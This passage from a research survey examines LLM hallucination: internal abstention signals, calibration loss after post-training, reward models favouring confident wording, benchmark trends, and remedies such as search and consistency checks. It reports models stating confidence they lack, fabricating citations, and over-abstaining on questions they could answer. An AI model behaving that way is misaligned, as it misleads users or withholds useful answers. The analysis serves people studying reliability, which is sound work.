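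Ferrando and colleagues excluded names for which the model got only one fact right. Their experiment therefore shows that models distinguish clear cases, but it provides little evidence about partly known names like Karpathy's. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) addresses these more directly, using Llama and Mistral models, by separating errors that draw on real associations with the subject from errors that don't. In the early layers, the models' representations of subjects in the first group resemble those of subjects they answer correctly about, while representations of subjects in the second group differ. The paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. A detector that relies on those states would tend to miss a plausible mistake about a familiar person.

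### Why a warning signal can fail to stop an answer

A model's internal state also partly predicts whether the answer it is about to give will be wrong. Ferrando and colleagues looked only at questions that an earlier Gemma chat model had answered. They found an internal pattern that was present before the answer began and separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined why such signals don't always lead to an abstention. They tested ten newer open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information. Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every word or fragment it could start with. The researchers subtracted the highest score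 among those that would begin an abstention from the highest score among all the others. If the result is positive, the model leans toward answering. This measure matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

The measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5% of each model's components. Those that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to override them. Making the answering components ten times stronger almost eliminated needless abstentions, but making the abstaining components a thousand times stronger barely reduced the unsupported answers.

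Some of the information also gets lost when the model adds up its components' contributions. A small program trained on the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did. One limit of the study is that detecting an unanswerable question differs from detecting that one never learned the answer to an ordinary question. The study also looks only at the first word of a reply, so "Probably 1912" would presumably count as an answer despite the hedge.

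*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a study of Polish names, repeated the steering experiment on a newer model, Gemma-4-12B. Steering toward familiarity reduced refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero, and steering away from it raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%. But among obscure or invented athletes, the familiarity signal did not predict which ones the model refused to discuss. Activity in later layers did, so familiarity is probably not the only influence on refusals in this model either.

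An internal signal can also be wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that internal confidence governs when Gemma 3 27B abstains on multiple-choice questions. That confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.62. The model's activity just before answering did no better, with an AUROC of 0.59. A model that always acted on such a signal would still give many confident wrong answers.

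### What post-training does to calibration

The GPT-4 calibration measurements mentioned earlier come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It then grouped the options by probability and plotted how often those in each group were correct. For the pretrained model, the points lay close to the diagonal that represents perfect calibration. After post-training, they were much further from it. Post-training had little effect on exam scores, though, and it improved results on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions.

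*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar comparison on six newer open models. Each model was tested before post-training, after post-training with questions given as plain text, and after post-training with questions given in the chat format that users normally see. The table gives the calibration error on MMLU in percentage points.

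| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training raised the error by 13.1 points on average and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat format added another 2.7 points to the error and 1.1 points to accuracy. The increase in error was smaller in the larger model of each family, but it did not disappear.

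Not every stage of post-training has this effect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one also trained on example replies, and one trained on example replies and then on preferences between replies. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. According to the paper, this is because pretraining and training on examples both penalize a model whose probabilities don't match how often each answer occurs, while the preference method, DPO, does not.

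### Do reward models favor assured wording?

Developers train reward models on human ratings to score replies automatically. If a reward model gives confident replies higher scores whether or not they are correct, an assistant trained to earn high scores will learn to sound confident.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on pairs of replies in which one was already marked as better. They added a random confidence score to each reply, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even if the reply was bad. When the worse reply had the high score and the better reply the low one, the reward models chose the worse reply much more often than without scores.

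Assistants showed the same tendency. Before training on preferences, the models that Leng and colleagues examined gave a fairly wide range of confidence scores on a test of common-sense questions. Afterward, most scores were near the top of the scale. The researchers then retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. Assistants trained with it were better calibrated than those trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that the ordinary reward model's preference causes some of the overconfidence.

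This result only partly supports the idea that reward models learn to prefer confident answers from human raters. Their training data generally contain no confidence scores, so raters can't have taught this preference directly. It may have carried over from the assured tone of the replies that raters chose, but the experiment did not test that. A line reading "Confidence: 9" also differs from an opening like "Of course!", and user studies are needed to learn how people respond to such wording.

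### Internal probability and stated confidence

A model's stated confidence could still be useful if it reflected the probability the model internally assigns to its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* by asking 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as multiple choice, the average correlation between the rating and the internal probability was 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Post-trained models did not have a significantly higher correlation than pretrained ones, and their ratings had a larger calibration error (28.7 points compared with 19.1).

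Part of the reason is that models' confidence ratings hardly vary. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Zhang and colleagues found that adding remarks such as praise or criticism to a prompt could raise a model's ratings without bringing them closer to its internal probabilities.

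In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the internal probability. In the worst cases, a model was usually wrong and spread its probability over several answers, but still reported high confidence. The internal probabilities were also unreliable. Gemma 3 4B answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 50 points measured from internal probabilities and 78 points measured from stated confidence.

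Stated confidence seems to have a partly separate origin inside the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) traces it to activity just after the answer, which explains a further 38% of the variation in stated confidence after accounting for token probabilities. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the pattern that tracks accuracy and the pattern that governs stated confidence are almost perpendicular, so changing one has almost no effect on the other. Steering stated confidence to match the model's internal estimate of accuracy improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

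This result suggests that models have good internal estimates but report them badly. Although this seems to conflict with the weak signal in Gemma 3 27B, both findings can be true because a well-calibrated estimate can still distinguish poorly between right and wrong answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) also shows that stated confidence can look better or worse than internal probability depending on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

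A model's stated confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They put the same answer in either the assistant's part of the conversation or the user's. Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the measure of confidence. Since the answer was the same, the extra confidence can't reflect better knowledge.

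### What this predicts for festivals, dishes and saints

The Karpathy example suggests a prediction about culture. Suppose a saint's name appears thousands of times in the training text because churches and streets bear it, but only one page describes a village's procession in the saint's honor. The familiar name would suppress the model's default refusal, and the model would invent details of the procession. If the name were rare, the model would be more likely to refuse. The mathematical argument about one-off facts implies that a pretrained model makes more errors as facts become rarer. In a post-trained assistant, though, confident falsehoods might be most common for moderately well-known names, because the assistant would abstain on some of the most obscure ones instead of making errors.

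This prediction is untested. The closest experiment is Brzezinka's study of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, along with 240 invented names. He grouped the real names by how often people view their Polish Wikipedia pages. He then used each model's internal activity at the end of a question such as "Who is X?" to calculate a score for how familiar the name was.

All four model families separated real names from invented ones, but they differed in whether the familiarity score also reflected how well known a real name was. The correlation between the score and page views ranged from 0.28 to 0.57 in Bielik and PLLuM, two families adapted to Polish, but never exceeded 0.11 in the multilingual Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models. Additional training on Polish text seems to explain the difference, because two PLLuM models had clearly higher correlations than the models their developers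 had started from (0.28 against 0.10, and 0.36 against 0.19).

The answers followed a similar pattern. Bielik-11B was right 6% of the time about the least-viewed tenth of names and 68% of the time about the most-viewed tenth. Qwen3-14B was right only 16% of the time even about the most-viewed names, but still answered confidently. Gemma-4-12B was the only model that declined some questions without being steered to do so. When it did answer, it was right a quarter of the time about the most-viewed names and never about the least-viewed. An AI model graded the answers, and a second model agreed with about 90% of the grades in a sample.

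The Gemma result fits the idea that a recognizable name can trigger an answer even when the model doesn't know enough to give one. Qwen3's errors don't support this mechanism in the same way, because the model showed no tendency to refuse, so a familiar name had nothing to switch off. The study's questions also covered only who or what each name referred to. A proper test would use festivals, dishes or saints and vary the name's familiarity separately from the model's knowledge of the details.

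The language of the question seems to matter less than familiarity with the name. When Brzezinka asked the Gemma-4 models about the same Polish names in English, the models' familiarity signal did not improve. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports that models represent the difference between known and unknown questions in the same middle and upper-middle layers across languages. It also reports that a simple mathematical adjustment can transfer this signal from one language to another. If this also holds for cultural content, asking in English would not protect a user from an invented answer about a local custom.

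## Question tests across model generations

A question test records what a model writes when it doesn't know the answer, regardless of its internal signals. The four grades described earlier come from one such test, AA-Omniscience. It is useful for tracking how models' responses have changed since November 2025, because the company Artificial Analysis has run dozens of models on it with the same instructions. Until October 2026 the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models answer without web search or other tools, and its index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

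### Where the questions come from

Jackson and colleagues wanted a test they could enlarge without paying people to write questions, so they built a program around OpenAI's GPT-5 to write them. It takes facts from official documentation and other well-regarded publications and turns each into a question whose answer is a name, date, number or place. It then revises or discards questions that are ambiguous or that depend on one particular text. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when the documentation for the programming language Python was last edited. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several developers to make sure the final set was hard.

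The percentages below therefore describe difficult, specialist questions, and error rates on everyday questions should be much lower. They also describe fairly plain assertions, because the instructions ask for the answer alone, and a reply that admits ignorance but suggests two possible names counts as not attempted.

The method leaves out most culturally specific content. Jackson and colleagues chose their six fields (business, law, health, software, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences) partly because these account for 44% of American wages. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other languages or cultural settings. The requirement for a published source excludes knowledge that a community has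 not written down. The filter for ambiguity would also remove a question about what Indian families give new parents if the question didn't name a region.

Artificial Analysis has a separate multilingual ranking covering 16 languages, including Yoruba and Burmese. But it uses four-option multiple-choice questions and counts only correct answers, so it can't show how often a model invents an answer in those languages. Tests that ask for short answers about local facts, such as MSQA, are better suited to measuring this.

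### From below zero to the forties

When Jackson and colleagues published their first results in November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead later that month with an index of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, 14 percentage points more than the previous best. Its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that there were still only five models above zero in January 2026.

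Scores then rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33 in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June. A September leaderboard from Jackson and colleagues lists GPT-6 Astra at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 43, with Fable 5.1 answering 67% of the questions correctly.

Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and has an index of 43, so 67 − 43, or 24%, of its answers were wrong. The remaining 9% were partial answers and abstentions. More precise figures from Artificial Analysis (2026) confirm this. Fable 5.1 was right on 67.2% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, so it was wrong on 72.6% of the other 32.8%, which is 23.8% of the total. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, so it abstained on 6.6%, and the remaining 2.4% or so were partial answers.

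The table gives the same breakdown for several models. The percentages of wrong and unanswered questions, and the two negative indices, are calculated from published figures, so some are off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Results from | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
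| GPT-5 (high effort) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

In November 2025, even the leading models gave almost as many wrong answers to these questions as correct ones. By September 2026, Fable 5.1 did much better, but about a quarter of its answers were still wrong.

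### Knowing more and guessing less

The share of wrong answers depends on how much a model knows and on what it does when it doesn't know:

- wrong answers, as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

A developer can reduce confident false statements by teaching the model more facts, which raises accuracy, or by making it more willing to abstain, which lowers the hallucination rate. The index doesn't show which change occurred, because it rises by the same amount when a correct answer replaces an abstention as when an abstention replaces a wrong answer.

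Gemini 3.1 Pro improved almost entirely by more often declining to answer. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Accuracy barely changed. An early 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis lists 55% for the new model and 56% for the old one (first reported as 53%). The share of wrong answers therefore fell from about 39% to 22%.

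The new model also seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have answered incorrectly. Partial answers and abstentions rose by about 18 points. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined that many more questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen by roughly 10 points, because more than half of its answers were correct. The new model's accuracy was only one point lower. New knowledge may have offset a larger loss, but the result suggests that the new model had usable information about which of its answers were doubtful. Experiments on the internal activity of smaller models also suggest that models have such information.

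Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, changed in the opposite direction. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, its index was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. If Opus 4.8's accuracy was between 40% and 55%, a plausible range, these changes imply that accuracy rose by 9 or 10 points and the share of wrong answers by 2 or 3, so the index improved even though Opus 5 made slightly more false statements.

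Fable 5.1 answered 1.8% more of the questions correctly than Fable 5 and 1.8% more of them wrongly. These changes cancelled out, so the index stayed at 43.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved in both respects. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an accuracy 4 points higher. Together with Astra's index of about 43, these figures imply that Astra got 62% of the questions right and 19% wrong, while Sol got 58% right and 39% wrong. If only accuracy had changed, Astra would still have got about 35% wrong, so most of the reduction in wrong answers came from declining to answer more often.

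Greater knowledge alone can raise a model's hallucination rate, as in the earlier example of a model and its successor. But it can't fully explain the increases for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, because their wrong answers also increased as a share of all questions.

Changes in grading can have a similar effect. In June 2026 Fable 5 had an index of 40 and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, a hallucination rate of 55%. Together these imply that it answered 61% of questions correctly and 21% wrongly. By September, Artificial Analysis gave the same model 65.4% correct and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which implies 22% wrong. The hallucination rate had risen by almost 9 points, while the share of wrong answers had barely changed. The most likely cause is an August update in which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the grading of several tests, including this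 one. Differences of a few points between models tested before and after August 2026 therefore mean little.

The figures for the two Fable models also include answers from an older Claude model. Anthropic reroutes requests that its safety filters flag to the older model, and Artificial Analysis left this rerouting on. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 for a broader index, rerouting occurred in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions.

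Knowledge and restraint also depend on different things. Among models with published weights, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. A model can easily show restraint without knowing much, but it won't be very useful. The lowest rate on the September leaderboard, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that almost never gave a wrong answer when it couldn't give the right one. Claude 4.5 Haiku was a milder case in 2025. It had one of the lowest hallucination rates, but it knew so little that it still gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

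Hallucination rates among stronger models fell sharply in the spring of 2026. Grok 4.20 set a record low of 22% in March, and a second version reached 17% on the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues maintain. Grok 4's rate had been 64% a few months earlier.

Anthropic's models showed a different pattern. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, wrong answers fell from 31% to 24% of all questions. This fall came entirely from greater knowledge, since the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%. If Fable 5.1 had the same accuracy but the older model's hallucination rate, it would have been wrong on only about 16% of the questions. Models therefore do not automatically become more cautious as they improve, and whether they do seems to depend on choices developers make in training.

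### Version 1.1 and the newest models

By autumn 2026 models were answering many of the original questions correctly, so Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on the same 42 topics. The company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 published questions that developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. A different model now grades the answers. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

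Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an index of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The leaderboard's list of top results omits Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so these figures can't be used to compare either model with the others.

Gemini 4 Carbon's index of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and abstained or answered in part on the other 37% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its index of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong and abstained or answered in part on the other 10%. Excluding partial answers, about 93% of Carbon's answers were correct, compared with 76% of Fable 5.1's.

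Out of 100 such questions, Fable 5.1 gives about nine more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. That is probably true of most specialist questions when the user can't check the answer, but a user who wants leads to follow up might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

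Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model in the same family, has a hallucination rate of only 4%, the lowest on the leaderboard. But it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly and declined to answer many of the others. If it had answered half correctly, 4% of the rest, or 2% of all questions, would have been wrong, and its index would have been 48, enough to put it among the top three.

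These results show that a leading model can make very few confident false statements on a hard test of memory, at least when told that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The test does not measure how these models behave without that instruction.

AA-Omniscience now also counts toward Artificial Analysis' overall index, which combines nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the total, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%. By contrast, most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who wants to rank high on the index now has a reason to discourage guessing, though this does not prove that the new scoring made Google's models more cautious.

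Faulty answer keys also weaken an automated test, and they matter more as models improve. Version 1.1 corrected some of them in the original questions. If a few remain, they hardly affect the result of a model that is wrong half the time, but they could account for a noticeable part of the apparent errors of a model that is wrong on 5% of the questions.

### Is hallucination still the main weakness?

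Some experienced users think the problem has largely receded. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In November 2026 he wrote in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that the model was close to matching human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He said its abilities were still uneven, but that this "jaggedness" was "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

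Mollick bases this on projects he gave the model. In one, Fable 5.2 rebuilt a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941. It produced a website with a piece on each of the 35 major works on the reading list and poems annotated with Auden's published comments. Mollick checked the result himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors. The faults he found were in taste and judgment. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring.

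In another project, the model designed and wrote a study of how filing fees affect the number of new companies. Mollick thought the design was clever and the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students, but at 182 pages it was unpublishable. GPT-6 Pro reviewed the paper and twice found problems that needed fixing.

This evidence has strengths that AA-Omniscience lacks, since it comes from realistic tasks in several fields and involves a newer model. Fable 5.2 could also read sources as it worked, and in the Auden project it used separate agents to check its claims against them. A model that would misremember a date can look it up, and if it doesn't, another agent can catch the mistake. Mollick's experience is therefore compatible with high error rates on questions answered from memory. Checking whether his impression holds more widely requires tests that allow searching,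 such as HalluHard, described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

But a few projects can't establish an error rate, and confident falsehoods are easy to miss without an answer key. Mollick says that nobody, including him, has fully checked the results of the company study. Other AI systems did some of the checking, and they may share the first model's mistakes. Auden is also a famous English-language poet with a large published record. The fact-checking agents would have far fewer sources for a village ritual that appears in one local newspaper.

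Anthropic's own assessment partly supports Mollick. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's report on Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with looser restrictions. In trials with teams of biologists and other specialists, the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". It cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. Claiming that an old idea is new can be a confident falsehood, though of a different kind from an invented date or name, and it takes an expert to notice.

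The Auden project had a similar problem. When Mollick asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, Fable 5.2 wrote confident interpretations that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. It corrected this within minutes, but only after he pointed it out. A short-answer test would not have detected the problem, because these questions have no single correct answer.

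## Trials of technical remedies

Web search is an obvious remedy because it lets a model look things up instead of guessing from memory. It works very well on short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) note in *HalluHard* that GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA. That is close to the maximum, because about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong. They built a harder test to see what happens when people ask for explanations instead of single facts, and then ask follow-up questions.

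### Web search

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One law question concerns a defendant who said, the night before the alleged crime, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The question is whether a witness may repeat this in court. A second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two answers, so every conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

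An automated judge checks the citations. In law, research and medicine, it breaks each answer into claims, picks five at random and searches for the cited sources in up to five rounds. It can read full texts, including PDFs, while an earlier judge of this kind could read only search snippets. A claim fails if its source doesn't exist, doesn't match the citation or doesn't fully support the claim. A programming answer fails as a whole if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three non-programming fields, which gave up to 1,500 claims per model and field.

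On about 120 claims from research answers, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time about whether a source was real and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim. A failed claim may be true but go slightly beyond its source, so the failure rates overstate the number of falsehoods. But the judge skips hedged statements, so it counts only claims the model stated plainly.

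The table gives failure rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
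| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search cut Opus 4.5's average failure rate from 60% to about 30%. Most of the improvement came in research and medicine, where the model had done worst without search. The failure rate was slightly higher with search in two cases, Opus 4.5 on programming and GPT-5.2 on law.

On research questions, Fan and colleagues also measured bad citations and unsupported claims separately. With search, the share of Opus 4.5's claims that cited a non-existent or mismatched source fell from 38.6% to 7%, and the share that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. The second measure seems to include the first, because the judge was told to count a claim as unsupported whenever its source wasn't real. If so, the share of claims that cited a real source but went beyond it or misreported it fell from about 45% to 22.5%. Among claims with a real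 source, about three in four were unsupported without search and one in four with it.

One failed claim cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the mistake. With search, about three-quarters of Opus 4.5's unsupported research claims were of this kind, citing a real source that did not support them. GPT-5.2 had a higher rate of unsupported claims than Opus 4.5, at 51.6% even with search. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias.

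In the three fields with citations, failure rates also rose from turn to turn, and models repeated some of the wrong references from their first answers. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 20% of these references and Opus 4.5 repeated 4%. A model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so it can treat its own earlier mistake as fact. The repeated references show that this happens, but it may not explain the whole increase, since follow-up questions may also be harder. In programming, the failure rate fell over the conversation, apparently because requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

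All these models date from late 2025, and newer ones may search and read better. Search also depends on what people have published, which matters for the local facts covered in the next section.

### Longer reasoning

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers let users choose how much of this reasoning the model does. Fan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on the law questions, without search.

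| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.2 did much better with low reasoning effort than with none, but medium effort did worse than low, and Opus 4.5 hardly changed. DeepSeek's reasoning model failed about as often as its ordinary one, averaging 76.8% and 75.8% respectively across the four fields. This may be partly because models write longer, more detailed answers when they reason more, and so make more claims that could be wrong. GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources with no reasoning and 920 at high effort. More reasoning also takes more time and computation, and it can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

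In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues used 350 short questions to test when models decline to answer. Some questions were about real but obscure things, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording to ask about invented artworks and papers. The models often abstained on the invented items but tended to guess about the obscure real ones. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 abstained more, especially on the obscure items, while DeepSeek showed the opposite trend.

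Fan and colleagues suggest that a guess about an obscure work has some chance of being right because the work leaves traces in the training text, whereas an invented work leaves none. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly declined to name a sport for an unknown person but credited Andrej Karpathy with a real paper that he did not write. A test made up only of invented subjects will therefore make a model look more cautious than it is. Culturally specific subjects, such as a real procession in a small town, are more like obscure works than invented ones.

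### Comparing two answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the second time. Kalai and colleagues based a consistency check on this and tried it on four leading models in February 2026. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained.

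The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions are calculated from two published scores: accuracy, and accuracy minus the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | No answer, without → with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
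| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models. It removed only a third from Opus 4.5, which already abstained on a third of the questions. Perhaps Opus 4.5 had already declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied. The check works on arbitrary guesses but does little about consistent errors, because a mistake that the model makes both times passes.

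The check also costs money, because the system must produce two answers and a comparison for each question. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on the experiment, including the runs with stated scoring rules, and attribute the high cost to the models' reasoning. The larger obstacle to adoption may be that the check lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who cared only about the usual leaderboard score would leave it out, even though it would spare GPT-5's users 30 wrong answers for every seven right ones lost.

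### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which the question states how many points the model gets for abstaining. They tried rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 points, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer under the formula derived earlier. A model should abstain more as the reward rises, and all four models did.

With a penalty of 1, each model scored higher when it knew the rule, and higher still with the consistency check added.

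| Model | Rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

When abstaining earned nothing, Kalai and colleagues told the models always to answer and used the second sample to pick the better of two answers. This raised accuracy by 1 or 2 percentage points, so the technique no longer hurt a model's score at any penalty. Without the technique, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing every question. The models adjusted to the penalties, but by much less than their error rates required.

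Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found even less adjustment than Kalai and colleagues did. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, they told models they would lose from 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models still answered almost every question, including those in Humanity's Last Exam, and telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The two trials used different questions and mostly different models, so it isn't clear why their results differed.

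A rise in abstentions can also be misleading. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the same kind of scoring rule to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a threshold of 75%, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions, which rose to 91% when Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'". With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. In eight other open models, some with 32 billion parameters, the change never exceeded 5 points.

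The models' responses therefore depended on the wording and very little on the number. The models also declined to answer far too often. At a threshold of 50%, one version of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, declined 483 of 500 questions, although it got 32% of those right when forced to answer. In another experiment, Moon gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct and had them decide whether to give it. The threshold still had very little effect, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

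### Applying the threshold outside the model

If a model doesn't follow the rule, a separate program can apply it. The program gets a confidence estimate for each answer and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the estimate is below the threshold.

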